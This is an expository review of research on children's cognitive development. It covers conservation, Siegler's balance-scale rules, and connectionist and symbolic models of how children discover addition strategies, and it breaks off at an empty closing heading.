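These researchers mostly compared children who conserve with children who don't. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler describes the traditional picture, in which five-year-olds understand the liquid task in terms of the water's height and seven-year-olds in terms of what the experimenter did to the water. In *How Does Change Occur* (1995), he tested this picture with a microgenetic study, which follows individuals closely while they are changing.

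Siegler chose five-year-olds who did not yet pass number conservation problems and trained them over four sessions. One group learned only whether each answer was right. A second group also explained their own answers. In a third group, the experimenter gave the correct answer and asked the children how they thought she knew it.

Most children used several kinds of explanation for their answers about the rows, and they went on using the weaker ones after they had found a better one. The same child might say on one problem that a row had more because it was longer, count the checkers on another, and say on a third that the experimenter had only moved them. Sometimes a child couldn't give a reason at all. Children whose explanations were more varied at the start also tended to learn more.

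Children who explained the experimenter's reasoning learned the most. Those who explained their own answers, some of which were wrong, learned less, so being asked to explain was not enough by itself. A child who has just said that the longer row has more, and then has to work out why somebody would disagree, must look for another way of judging the rows. This is consistent with Piaget's view that conflict between ideas drives development. But the mixture of explanations from the beginning does not fit a strict stage theory.

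A stage theorist could reply that Siegler chose children who were about to change. Five-year-olds who fail number conservation are often only a year or so from passing it, and van der Maas and Molenaar expect old and new ways of thinking to coexist during a transition. This is a fair objection to using the study as evidence about all ages. To answer it, researchers would have to measure how long children stay in the mixed state, which would take more than four sessions.

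The study also doesn't rule out sudden improvement in some children. In *A computational analysis of conservation*, Shultz (1998) built a neural network that learned to conserve. Its performance improved suddenly when it formed new representations of what the experimenter had done. Shultz used this result to suggest how children's sudden improvements might happen, though they may have a different cause. The network also went through a period of choosing the longer row, which is a sensible mistake because adding objects to a row usually makes it longer.

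### Change across domains

Piaget's claim was about a child's thinking as a whole, and conservation is only one part of that. If a new stage reorganised the whole, a child who made unusual progress in one kind of reasoning in a given year should tend to make unusual progress in others. The most direct recent test comes from *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026). In its four studies, children did many tests of attention, memory and reasoning, but no conservation tasks.

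In one study, researchers tested 313 children in Cyprus three times, a year apart. The children were between 6 and 11 at the start, so many were at the ages Piaget assigned to concrete operations. The researchers estimated how far each child had moved ahead or fallen behind in attention, working memory, inductive reasoning and deductive reasoning, allowing for her starting level. Changes in one domain were practically uncorrelated with changes in another, with an average correlation of 0.03 in the first year and −0.04 in the second. A child's earlier score in one domain also did not reliably help predict her later score in another, as none of the 24 links they tested remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The best predictor of a child's later reasoning was her earlier score on the same kind of reasoning.

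Scores at a single point in time look much more unified. In another of the studies, with 425 participants aged about 4 to 17, the average correlation between scores in different domains was 0.54. It fell to about 0.16 when the researchers controlled for age and gender, so much of the apparent unity probably came from differences in age, as in Fischer's shoe-size example.

The near-zero correlations may understate how closely the changes are linked. A change score combines the errors of two tests, and some of the changes in these studies were hard to measure reliably, which would weaken any correlation between them. Annual tests could also miss a reorganisation that spreads from one domain to another at an irregular pace. Another of the studies, with 268 children in Athens, found a common pattern in one year's changes. It accounted for 41 per cent of the variation and centred on working memory,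 visual puzzles and relating several rules at once. In Cyprus, however, the children who gained most in one year were not the ones who gained most in the next. Demetriou and colleagues suggest treating Piaget's stages as states that children tend towards at different times and by different routes. This keeps some of his sequence but gives up the idea that all children of a certain age share a single organisation.

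### How conservation fares on the stage criteria

Piaget's stage account of conservation fails most clearly on coherence across tasks. Children solve logically identical problems at ages years apart, and the 2026 data show little sign that progress spreads reliably from one domain to another. The best evidence for stages comes from Gelman's training study, where training on number and length transferred to liquid and clay. This transfer suggests a shared understanding of quantity, but nothing as broad as a stage of thought.

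Children generally conserve number first, then amount, then weight, but the order in which they master conservation and class inclusion varies from child to child. It is reasonable to argue that older children's thinking differs in kind from preschoolers', since older children can reason about quantities they haven't counted, but preschoolers can already do part of this with small sets. The evidence doesn't settle whether the change is abrupt. Mixed states were common among Siegler's five-year-olds, and nobody has shown that children pass through them quickly. Processing capacity is a plausible independent cause, but it can't explain why children conserve the amount of clay before its weight.

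## The balance scale and whether gradual learning can look like a stage

Most conservation studies compared children before a change with children after it, so they couldn't show how abrupt the change was. Psychologists have examined a change more closely with the balance scale, a task that Inhelder and Piaget introduced in the 1950s. A child sees a beam, like a small seesaw, with evenly spaced pegs on each side of the pivot. While a block keeps the beam still, an experimenter puts one or more equally heavy weights on one peg on each side. The child only predicts which side would go down, or whether the beam would stay level, if the block were removed. She usually isn't told whether she was right.

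### Siegler's four rules

In 1976 Siegler proposed that children make these predictions with one of four rules. A child who uses Rule I compares only the number of weights on each side. With Rule II she also compares their distances from the pivot, but only when the numbers are equal. With Rule III she always considers both, and guesses or improvises when one side has more weights but the other side's weights are farther from the pivot. With Rule IV she multiplies the number of weights on each side by their distance. This product is the torque, or turning force, and the side with the larger torque goes down.

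Suppose there are three weights at distance 2 on the left and two weights at distance 4 on the right. The torques are 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8, so the right side goes down. A child using Rule I chooses the left, because three is more than two. A child using Rule II also chooses the left, because she considers distance only when the numbers of weights are equal. A child using Rule III guesses and has about one chance in three of being right, while a child using Rule IV answers correctly.

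A correct answer to this problem doesn't prove that a child uses Rule IV, though. Some older children add the number and the distance instead of multiplying them, and 3 + 2 = 5 against 2 + 4 = 6 also favours the right side. Siegler therefore gave children several types of problem and looked at the pattern of their answers. Gobet (1999), in *Simulations of Stagewise Development with a Symbolic Architecture*, lists the results to expect from each rule:

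| Type of problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides identical, or only the weights differ | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Only the distances differ (a distance problem) | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Weight and distance conflict, and the heavier side falls | Right | Right | Guess | Right |
| They conflict, and the side with the greater distance falls | Wrong | Wrong | Guess | Right |
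| They conflict, and the beam balances | Wrong | Wrong | Guess | Right |

According to the table, children who move from Rule II to Rule III should get worse at conflict problems where the heavier side falls, going from nearly always right to right about a third of the time. A general improvement with age wouldn't cause this decline.

Siegler counted a child as using a rule if it matched at least 20 of her 24 answers. Gobet reports that, by this standard, the rules described about 93 per cent of the children over four. Children seemed to progress through the rules in order as they got older, although Rule II was unstable and some people never reached Rule IV. Most of the argument about stages concerns the change from Rule I to Rule II, which shows up on distance problems.

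### McClelland's network

In *Parallel distributed processing* (1989), the psychologist James McClelland used the task to show how a connectionist network could develop. His network has 20 input units. Five stand for one to five weights on the left, five for one to five weights on the right, and the other ten for the distances on each side. The example above would switch on four of the 20 units. The input doesn't encode that four weights are more than three, so the network has to learn this from the outcomes.

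The input units connect to four hidden units, two for weight and two for distance. These connect to two output units, one for each side of the beam. Researchers count the answer as "left side down" if the left output is above two-thirds, "right side down" if it is below one-third, and "balance" if it is in between.

McClelland trained the network on all 625 possible problems, but repeated those with equal distances on the two sides. Weight and distance problems were mixed together from the beginning, and the network learned about weight first because it had more practice with it. He assumed that children, too, have more experience with differences in weight than in distance.

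McClelland and Jenkins, in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (1991), describe what happened inside the network over four training runs. The network at first answered "balance" to everything. After that, its answers met Siegler's criterion for one of the four rules on 85 per cent of tests. In one run, the connections for weight were organised by the 20th round of training, and the network's answers matched Rule I. During the next 20 rounds the distance connections also began to organise, but the answers still matched Rule I because the outputs for distance problems remained in the "balance" range. A little more training pushed those outputs out of that range, and the answers then matched Rule II and, soon afterwards, Rule III. The network reached Rule IV only some of the time.

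Some of this abruptness comes from the scoring. If the left output for a distance problem rises evenly from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the researcher records "balance" four times and then "left". But the learning itself also speeds up, because changing one connection has little effect while the next connection is weak.

A chain of two connections shows why. Call their strengths *a* and *b*, let the output be *a* × *b*, and let the correct output be 1. With the usual squared-error loss, gradient descent changes *a* in proportion to (1 − *ab*) × *b*. This is 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.10, when both strengths are 0.1; 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38, when both are 0.5; and 0.19 × 0.9, or about 0.17, when both are 0.9. Learning is slow, then fast, then slow again, even though the learning procedure stays the same.

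The network gives rule-like answers without containing any of Siegler's rules, so a child could also give such answers without having a rule in mind. However, McClelland and Jenkins acknowledge that giving weight and distance separate hidden units helped the network. Without this separation, its development looked much less like a series of stages.

### The search for transition signs

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated McClelland's simulations and looked for the signs of a transition that catastrophe theory predicts. According to Gobet, they checked the change from Rule I to Rule II for a two-peaked distribution of scores, an empty region between the peaks and a sudden jump. They found no evidence of a stage transition and concluded that PDP networks could not reproduce the discontinuities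 that psychologists had found in children.

The most thorough search for these signs in children came five years later. In *Evidence for the Phase Transition from Rule I to Rule II* (2001), Brenda Jansen and van der Maas gave 314 children aged 6 to 10 a paper version of the balance scale task. They thought children who use Rule I fail to notice distance, so they made distance gradually easier to notice and then gradually harder.

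In a series of nine problems, each side of the beam had two weights. The weights on the left stayed on the first peg, while those on the right moved outwards from the second peg to the sixth, one peg at a time, and then back again. The difference between the two distances was therefore 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The right side should go down in every problem, but a child using Rule I always says "balance".

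If 1 is a correct answer and 0 is a wrong one, a child who shows hysteresis might produce 000111100. She begins to use distance when the difference reaches 4 and stops only when it has fallen to 2. In a sudden jump, 000111111, the child begins to use distance and doesn't go back. A child who notices only large differences would probably produce 000111000. Van der Maas and his colleagues call this the Maxwell pattern, but "graded" is a clearer name.

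Seven children showed hysteresis, 26 showed a sudden jump, and 11 showed the graded pattern. In a control series, the weights changed from black to white and back while the distances stayed the same. No children showed hysteresis or the graded pattern in this series, but nine showed a sudden jump, presumably because seeing one distance problem after another was enough to make them think about distance.

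Scores on separate tests before and after the series had two peaks, with relatively few children in between. Jansen and van der Maas didn't find divergence, for which they expected scores to separate more sharply when each side had five weights instead of one. They found the other four signs they looked for and concluded that the change from Rule I to Rule II was discontinuous. They also ran a second experiment, with 302 children and an adapted test.

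The evidence for hysteresis is weak, though. Three of the seven children stopped using distance only one step away from where they had started using it. One different answer from each child would have produced the graded pattern, so an ordinary slip could explain these cases. The control series can't rule this out, because its distances never changed. The two peaks are also weak evidence, since the distance problems were so alike.

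### Noise and attention

In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (2009), Schapiro and McClelland gave McClelland's original network almost the same test. They trained ten copies and treated each network at each point in training as one child, which gave them 560 test sessions. Unlike in the earlier replication, the scores formed two peaks. This may reflect which problems they used and which part of training they sampled, since they chose a period that roughly matched the children's range of scores.

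The original network showed no hysteresis or sudden jumps, and could not have, because its connections were fixed during the test and it always gave the same output for the same problem. If its output was "balance" at a distance difference of 3 when the difference was increasing, it had to be the same when the difference was decreasing.

Schapiro and McClelland therefore made two additions. They added a small amount of random noise to each unit's input, since people aren't perfectly consistent either. They also let the network's attention to weight and to distance change during the test, by adjusting a number called the gain. A hidden unit's activation became

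activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−gain × input))

With an input of 1, the activation is 0.73 when the gain is 1 and 0.88 when the gain is 2, so a higher gain on the distance units gives distance more influence on the answer.

The network received no feedback on its answers. After each problem, the program adjusted both gains to bring the network's outputs closer to the answer the network had just given. For example, if the outputs were 0.83 for left and 0.21 for right, the answer was "left", which corresponds to outputs of 1 and 0. The program then changed the gains so that a similar problem would produce a more definite answer. A network that had just begun to use distance could therefore become a little more sensitive to it on the next problem.

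The table compares the results on the rising and falling series. The figures are percentages of children or of the network's test sessions.

| | Children | Original network | Network with noise and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 314 | 560 | 1,680 |
| Hysteresis | 2.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Sudden jump | 8.3 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Graded pattern | 3.5 | 16.3 | 5.5 |

The extended network showed the same four signs as the children, including two-peaked scores and a partly empty middle region, and lacked the same fifth sign, divergence. Its scores also rose from the first test to the second, as the children's had.

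They had first tried letting the network's connections change during the test. This also produced hysteresis and sudden jumps, but the network did worse on the second test than on the first because it had learned to favour one side of the beam. Both signs can appear in a learner that is getting worse, so they can't by themselves show that it has reached a more advanced stage.

### The children who changed at once

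The extended network did not match all the children. On the tests before and after the series, a child using Rule I should score 1, and a child using Rule II should score 4. Schapiro and McClelland's figures imply that 54 children started at 1 and improved. Of these, 31 moved to 2 or 3, and 23 went straight to 4 or 5. When the network improved from a score of 1, its new score was 2 or 3 in 89 per cent of cases. More noise made its scores more variable but did not produce more jumps from 1 to 4.

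The sudden jumps within the series also differed between the network and the children. Nearly all of the network's jumps came when the distance difference rose from 1 to 2, which a slight increase in sensitivity can explain. Half of the children's jumps came at this point too, but 11 of the 26 came at a difference of 4 or 5. The network never jumped at 4, and Schapiro and McClelland couldn't test it at 5 because the network had only five pegs on each side.

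Schapiro and McClelland stress that only 3.5 per cent of all the children made large jumps. But most children weren't changing during the test, and about a third gave the Rule I answer throughout the series. Among the children who did change, large jumps were fairly common. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may use explicit rules, and suggest that a network with a different design might make larger jumps.

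The evidence for gradual change is better in the other children. Several studies have found that children are more likely to follow an advanced rule when the torques on the two sides differ greatly, although researchers disagree about whether this happens only with extreme differences. Van der Maas and Jansen also found that children who answered by Rule II took longer than expected on problems where weight and distance conflicted, since the rule requires them only to compare the weights on such problems. The extra time suggests that distance affected their thinking before it changed their answers, rather as it did in McClelland's network.

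In Siegler's overlapping waves model, a child who uses distance on some problems and ignores it on others is switching between strategies. Schapiro and McClelland think she may instead have one way of responding, in which distance counts for a little. A larger difference in distance would then be more likely to change her answer, just as a louder sound is easier to hear. A strategy theorist can explain the same answers, but must also explain why larger differences make her choose the better strategy.

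### The dispute over latent class analysis

These researchers also disagree about how to identify a rule. Siegler's requirement of 20 matching answers out of 24 was arbitrary. In *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997), Jansen and van der Maas proposed replacing it with latent class analysis, a statistical method that treats a sample as a mixture of a few hidden groups. The method estimates each group's size and how likely its members are to get each problem right. Researchers then check how well these estimates fit the actual answers and compare models with different numbers of groups.

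In the 2001 study, the analysis of the first test gave children in the Rule I group a 2 per cent chance of getting a distance problem right, and children in the Rule II group a 90 per cent chance. At those rates, about 6 per cent of the Rule I group would get exactly one of three distance problems right (3 × 0.02 × 0.98²), compared with about 3 per cent of the Rule II group (3 × 0.90 × 0.10²). Based on these problems alone, the analysis would probably put a child with that score in the Rule I group and treat her correct answer as a slip. Schapiro and McClelland would see it as possible evidence of a weak sensitivity to distance. They object that the analysis can't settle whether children fall into separate groups, because it assumes that they do.

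Schapiro and McClelland also showed that the results depend on which groups the researcher uses. In the 2001 analysis, the share of children in the Rule II group fell from 39 to 32 per cent between the first test and the second, even though the children had improved. Jansen and van der Maas used three groups for the first test and four for the second, so the same answers could put a child in different groups. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the first test's groups to both tests, Rule II rose from 39 to 50 per cent. With the second test's groups, it rose from 24 to 32 per cent.

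Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007) defend the method in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, arguing that it allows for children's mistakes without an arbitrary cut-off and measures how well the proposed rules fit. Another point in its favour is that it doesn't always find rules. The 1997 study fitted latent class models to 484 pupils' answers, but such models did not fit data from McClelland's network. However, a good fit to the children's answers shows only that separate groups describe them well. To show that separate groups describe them better than a graded account does, researchers would have to fit a graded model to the same answers and compare the two.

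The percentage of children showing signs of an abrupt change also depends on the method. Jansen and colleagues report the 2001 results as estimated proportions, with 2.9 per cent of children showing hysteresis and 9.6 per cent a sudden jump. Counting only exact patterns gives 2.2 and 8.3 per cent. The difference is small, so the case for an abrupt change doesn't depend on which method is used.

### Whether the change lasts

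Jansen and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on what makes children change rules. They tested 420 children aged 6 to 10 before and after a short series of problems, and again two weeks later. Some children got problems in which the distance difference gradually increased, others got problems meant to help them move beyond Rule II, and others got a control series. In half of the conditions, an experimenter gave feedback by releasing a real scale so that the children could see the answer.

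Among children who began with Rule I and saw the distance difference increase, an estimated 46 per cent moved to Rule II, and feedback made no detectable difference. In the control series without feedback, about 6 per cent did. Across all conditions, 35 children moved from Rule I to Rule II, and 29 of them were still using it two weeks later.

By contrast, few children who began with Rule II moved to Rule III without feedback. Of the 23 who did, 19 were back at Rule II two weeks later. Jansen and van der Maas had previously seen children alternate between Rules II and III, so development after Rule II looks more like overlapping waves than a stage.

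The lasting change is hard to explain with Schapiro and McClelland's network as they built it. The network improved during the test because its attention shifted, but they assumed that attention returns to normal between learning experiences. A child who improved only because of such a shift should have lost that improvement within two weeks. Schapiro and McClelland could add some lasting learning to the model, but when they let the connections change during the test, the network got worse.

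### Rival models

Other models can produce the signs too. *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task*, a 2003 paper by Van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas, presents a model with explicit rules and a graded level of activation for each piece of knowledge. When the difference in distance is noticeable enough, the model retrieves the idea that distance matters, which makes that idea easier to retrieve next time. A small boost to retrieval produces the graded pattern, a medium boost produces hysteresis, and a large one produces a sudden jump. Schapiro and McClelland point out that nobody had checked whether the model produces these patterns as often as children do. The model also doesn't explain how children become sensitive to weight and distance, whereas Schapiro and McClelland's network learns this from experience.

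Another kind of network adds hidden units as it learns. Jansen and colleagues report that latent class analysis did find rules in its answers, including Rules I and II, but some were rules that children never use. Gobet's model learns by adding branches to a tree of yes-or-no tests. In the four runs he analysed, its answers matched one of Siegler's rules 78 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 85 per cent that McClelland and Jenkins reported.

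### What a gradual learner can show

Catastrophe theory describes how gradual causes can have abrupt effects, so the small changes to the network's connections don't rule out a discontinuity. The fact that a network that learns gradually shows four of the signs therefore doesn't establish that the change in children is gradual. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004), in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*, give an example from a different kind of network that sorts inputs into categories. As they gradually varied how far inhibitory connections reached, the network changed abruptly from representing each category with a single unit to using several units for each.

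A more direct test is whether a system has two stable states under the same conditions, like the two valleys in van der Maas and Molenaar's theory. Researchers can test this in a network by working out where its activity settles as they vary one of its parameters. Schapiro and McClelland instead inferred gradual change from their network's small jumps and many intermediate scores, which is reasonable but less conclusive.

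Their network isn't entirely gradual. An output of 0.66 counts as "balance" and pulls the network's later outputs towards the middle, while an output of 0.67 counts as "left" and pushes them away from it. This threshold helps produce the hysteresis, and Van der Maas and Molenaar had warned that a modeller can build a jump into a model this way. But a child also has to choose one of three answers, and her choice may well affect how she sees the next problem.

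So the four signs don't show that a child has replaced one rule with another, because a learner with no explicit rules can produce them if its own answers reinforce its attention to distance. This weakens the argument from hysteresis most, because researchers had treated hysteresis as enough to establish a discontinuity. The size of the change is more informative. Most children changed by small amounts, but a substantial minority changed by more than the gradual model can easily explain.

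### The criteria applied to Rules I and II

The evidence on abruptness is therefore mixed, though stronger than it was for conservation. About 13 per cent of the children scored between the two peaks before the series and about 20 per cent after it, so mixed states are uncommon but not rare. Rule I generally comes before Rule II, but McClelland's network suggests that this order could come from children's greater experience with weight. It is still unclear whether children follow rules, which would make the two rules different in kind, or simply grow more sensitive to distance, which would make them different only in degree.

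Making distance more noticeable moved many children to Rule II, which is good evidence for one independent cause. But this explains a change on only one task. The experiments did not test whether children who begin to consider distance on the balance scale also begin to consider a second dimension elsewhere, such as the width of a glass.

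## Simple addition and the overlapping-waves model

Siegler developed much of the overlapping-waves model using small sums, where researchers can often watch how a child reaches her answer. A child who works out 3 + 5 on her fingers shows where she starts and stops counting, and if she does nothing visible, an experimenter can ask her what she did. In the balance scale experiments, researchers had to infer a child's method from her answers alone.

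### Observing children while they change

In *The microgenetic method*, Siegler and Crowley (1991) define the method by three features. Researchers observe individual children throughout the period of change, observe them often relative to how fast the change happens, and analyse what each child does trial by trial to infer the processes behind the change.

How often researchers need to observe children depends on how quickly the change happens. Weekly sessions are dense sampling for a change that takes a year, but they would miss one that starts and finishes between sessions. The microgenetic method takes a lot of work and usually covers few children, but it can catch a strategy that a child uses for only a few days. Inhelder also moved to microgenetic analysis in her later work, according to a Jean Piaget Society account of her career, so the method isn't used only by Piaget's critics.

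### Eight children learn to count on

Siegler and Eric Jenkins published the classic study of this kind in 1989. They followed eight children aged four and five for 11 weeks. The children could already add the way their preschool taught, but showed no sign of knowing a faster strategy, counting on from the larger number. An experimenter read each sum aloud, told the child whether her answer was right, gave her a gold star if it was, and asked how she had got it. Siegler and Jenkins then used her explanation and the videotape to decide which strategy she had used.

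Accounts of the timetable differ. Jones and VanLehn (1991), in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses*, describe weekly interviews of about 15 sums each, while Siegler later wrote of 30 sessions. Either way, each child solved well over a hundred sums.

The main strategies differ in how much counting they take. For 3 + 5:

| Strategy | What the child does | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Counts out three fingers, then five, then all eight | 16 |
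| Shortcut sum | Counts from 1 to 8 once, raising fingers as she goes | 8 |
| Counting from the first number | Starts at 3 and counts on to 8 | 5 |
| Min | Starts at 5 and counts "6, 7, 8" | 3 |
| Retrieval | Remembers the answer | 0 |

The preschool taught the sum strategy. The min strategy is named for the number of counts, which equals the smaller (minimum) of the two numbers. Siegler and Jenkins distinguished eight strategies, including four that used counting and others that involved recognising or guessing the answer. Later, children also use decomposition, for example turning 7 + 5 into 7 + 3 + 2. Reeve, Gray and colleagues (2018), in *Variability in Single Digit Addition Problem-Solving Speed Over Time*, list decomposition and retrieval as the more sophisticated strategies.

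All eight children invented the shortcut sum, and seven of them later invented the min strategy. As far as Siegler and Jenkins could tell, nobody had taught it to them at school, and the tapes show no help from the experimenter.

Five of the seven children first used the min strategy on small sums, such as 4 + 1 and 3 + 1, and some had already solved the same sum with an older strategy. This does not fit well with the assumption, made by many theories of learning, that people invent a new method when they get stuck (reach an impasse). The children took longer than usual on the sum where they made the discovery and on the ones just before it, so they may have been working something out, but their errors did not indicate that those sums were especially hard.

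Difficulty may still help children discover the min strategy. One of the seven first used it on 1 + 24, which is tedious to solve by counting from one. Grupe and Bray (1997), in *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems*, gave 27 kindergartners 12 sums in each session, twice a week for 12 weeks. Half the sums had two small numbers, a quarter had one larger number, and a quarter were "challenge" sums with a number of at least ten. The children made the same number of discoveries on each type. Since there were twice as many small sums as challenge sums, discovery was about twice as likely on any given challenge sum as on a small one.

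### How the new strategy spread

After discovering the min strategy, the children in the 1989 study mostly kept using their older strategies. In the eighth week, Siegler and Jenkins introduced challenge problems such as 2 + 23. Children who already knew the min strategy then used it much more, even on ordinary sums, but the problems didn't lead the others to discover it. In 1988, while the study was still under way, Siegler reported that use of the min strategy rose from 15 to 65 per cent of the sums on which children counted, within two sessions of the first challenge problems.

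That change was fast, but it followed an abrupt change in the problems. Van der Maas and Molenaar require a transition's causes to vary continuously, so by their standard it wouldn't count as evidence that the children's thinking had reorganised itself.

The children also differed in how well they understood the new strategy. Some could explain it the first time they used it, and one called it a "smart answer". Others said they had counted from one when the tape showed them starting at the larger number. Jones and VanLehn report that the more aware children went on to use the min strategy on about 60 per cent of the sums they solved by counting, and the less aware children on under 10 per cent. Awareness may have led children to use the strategy more, or using it often may have given them more chances to notice it. With so few children, it is hard to tell which came first.

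### The four claims of the model

The overlapping-waves model makes four claims about the shares of problems that one child solves with each strategy during a given period:

- **Variability:** for most of development, several shares are above zero at once.
- **Adaptive choice:** the shares depend on the problem, and a child uses each strategy most where it has the greatest advantage over her other strategies.
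- **Discovery:** new strategies join the old ones.
- **Gradual change:** the shares rise and fall over many problems, so a new strategy doesn't go from zero to 100 per cent at once.

Any of these could be false while the others were true. A child who picked strategies by rolling a die, for instance, would vary them, but her choices wouldn't be adaptive.

The evidence for variability is strong. For about 15 years, many psychologists believed that first- and second-graders solved all small sums with the min strategy, because their solution times rose in a straight line with the smaller number. In a 1987 study, Siegler found the same straight line when he averaged all the children's solution times, but the average hid a mixture of strategies. He also asked the children how they solved each sum, and they reported five strategies. Most children reported at least three, and they said they had used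 the min strategy on only 36 per cent of trials.

Children also adapt their choice of strategy to the problem. According to the caption to Macmillan's *Young children's strategy choices in (a) addition, (b) subtraction, and (c) multiplication*, four- and five-year-olds usually retrieve the answer to an easy sum like 2 + 2 and use a visible strategy for a harder one like 4 + 3. Kindergartners and first-graders use the min strategy much more often on 9 + 1, where it replaces ten counts with one, than on 5 + 5, where it only halves the counting. Young children also find it harder to start counting from a number other than one.

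### Choosing a strategy by its strength

A child could choose this well by thinking about how she thinks, but Siegler and his colleagues wanted to know whether simpler processes would be enough. They wrote a series of computer simulations, including ASCM, which Siegler published with Christopher Shipley in 1995. The version that Siegler described in 1988 solves a sum in these steps:

1. The program gives each strategy a strength, based on how fast and accurate it has been on this sum and on all sums. It then picks a strategy at random, with a probability proportional to its strength.
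2. If it picks a counting strategy, it counts, with some chance of a mistake at each count, and gives the result.
3. If it picks retrieval, it draws an answer from those it has linked to the sum, again in proportion to their strengths. If the link to 3 makes up 80 per cent of the total for 2 + 1, it draws 3 with a probability of 80 per cent.
4. It gives the retrieved answer only if the link is strong enough to pass a threshold. Otherwise it goes back to the first step.
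5. It strengthens the link between the sum and the answer it gave, and updates its record of the strategy's speed and accuracy.

ASCM added a middle level to the record, so a strategy's strength also depends on how well it has worked on sums with similar features.

Suppose that, for some sum, counting from one has a strength of 6, retrieval 3 and the min strategy 1. The total is 10, so the program picks them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. After practice, the strengths are 6, 8 and 6, which total 20, so the shares become 30, 40 and 30 per cent. The program now counts from one half as often, even though that strategy's strength is still 6. A decline in a strategy's use therefore doesn't show that the child has forgotten it or become worse at it.

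The smooth curves also depend on the rule for choosing. If the program always picked the strongest strategy, these same strengths would produce a staircase:

| | Counting from one | Retrieval | Min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength before practice | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Share if choice is proportional to strength | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share if the strongest always wins | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Strength after practice | 6 | 8 | 6 |
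| Share if choice is proportional to strength | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Share if the strongest always wins | 0% | 100% | 0% |

ASCM can't be independent evidence that development is gradual, because its proportional rule makes strategies overlap from the start. But it does show that one simple rule can produce many details of children's behaviour, such as which sums they retrieve and which errors they make. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths propose instead that people learn to predict how each strategy will perform on a problem and choose the one with the best balance of benefits and drawbacks.

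In ASCM, accurate counting also speeds the shift from counting to retrieval. Each time the program counts correctly, it strengthens the link between the problem and the right answer, which makes retrieval more likely to succeed next time. Similarly, Siegler reported that children who were more accurate with strategies such as counting also tended to retrieve correct answers more often.

### How SCADS proposes and rejects strategies

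ASCM chooses between strategies but can't discover new ones. Shrager and Siegler (1998) added the ability to discover strategies in *SCADS*. Siegler (2006) describes three additional parts in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*.

One part of the program is an "attentional spotlight", which gives extra processing resources to any strategy that the program hasn't mastered. With practice, a strategy needs less attention, and the program can use the spare resources to look for improvements.

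The program looks for ways to improve its strategies by applying two rules to a record of how it solved the previous sum. One rule removes repeated work. In the sum strategy, the program counts the fingers for 3 and for 5 and then counts all of them again, so it can drop a set of counts. Under the other rule, if a strategy has worked better with its steps in a particular order, such as larger number first, the program creates a version that always uses that order.

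These rules can also produce nonsensical strategies, such as counting the first number twice and ignoring the second. The program therefore checks each proposed strategy against a "goal sketch" before trying it, and rejects any that fail. The goal sketch requires a strategy to represent both numbers and include both in the total.

Shrager and Siegler added the goal sketch because the children in the 1989 study had invented several correct strategies and no conceptually wrong ones. Their many mistakes were slips in counting or memory. Other evidence came from five-year-olds who had not yet used the min strategy but rated it above an incorrect strategy when they saw someone else use it. SCADS discovers the same strategies as children, in the same order, without having to fail first.

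### Other explanations of the same discovery

Robert Neches had earlier built a program that went from the sum strategy to the min strategy by removing wasted steps. To get there, it had to pass through two intermediate strategies, one of which was counting from the first number. Siegler and Jenkins looked for both in children. Counting from the first number appeared on only six trials, all by one child who had already discovered the min strategy, and the other strategy never appeared. Testing for these intermediate strategies required dense observation, because a study that compared children only before and after the change couldn't have shown which strategies they used in between.

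Jones and VanLehn's program, GIPS, discovers the min strategy without any knowledge of what addition means. It begins with the sum strategy and records which conditions hold whenever a step succeeds. After many sums, it drops the conditions that the record shows are unnecessary. It first stops restarting its count for the second hand, which gives the shortcut sum, and later stops counting out the first number. It avoids bad strategies because, like the children, it is told after every sum whether the answer was right. Jones and VanLehn made the program fail sometimes when it counted the larger number second, because they assumed that children get confused there. Without those failures, the program wouldn't have learned to start with the larger number.

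Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014), in *Two Plus Three Is Five*, object that SCADS doesn't explain how a child acquires the goal sketch, and that it changes strategies much faster than children do. Their program learns by reinforcement, so it repeats actions that quickly lead to correct answers. It has no goal sketch, but it begins with the habits of a child who can count. After counting out the first number, it has a slight tendency to carry on to the next number instead of starting again at one, which leads to the shortcut sum. It answered 13.4 per cent of sums wrongly, compared with 15 per cent in the 1989 study, and most of its common errors were failures of memory. But Hansen and colleagues tested it only on sums up to 5 and without challenge problems.

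In *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, Giles, Perfors and Mollica present a more recent model that gives teaching the main role. Their simulated learner first imitates the teacher, and speed becomes a goal only later. It favors strategies that are simple, accurate and quick. Without the period of imitation, it starts by counting from the first number and then moves to the min strategy, skipping the strategies children begin with. With imitation, it moves from the sum strategy to the shortcut sum, then counting from the first number, then the min strategy. Giles and colleagues say that children follow this sequence, but Siegler and Jenkins saw only one child count from the first number, and that was after the child had used the min strategy. The model therefore has a problem similar to that of Neches's program.

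Very different programs can reach the min strategy, so a program's success is weak evidence that children reach it the same way. Better evidence would come from testing predictions on which the models disagree. In SCADS, a child using the shortcut-sum strategy keeps track of how much of the second number she has counted. Hansen and colleagues think she may instead keep counting until she reaches a total that sounds right. If so, she should do especially badly on sums whose answers she has never learned to recognise.

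Children also discover efficient methods outside addition. In *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, Yang, Thompson and Kidd asked children to sort animated rabbits by height while the heights were hidden. Piaget had used ordering by size to study concrete operations, and earlier research suggested that children struggle to do it systematically. Some children in this study found efficient methods on their own.

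### Discoveries that children don't report

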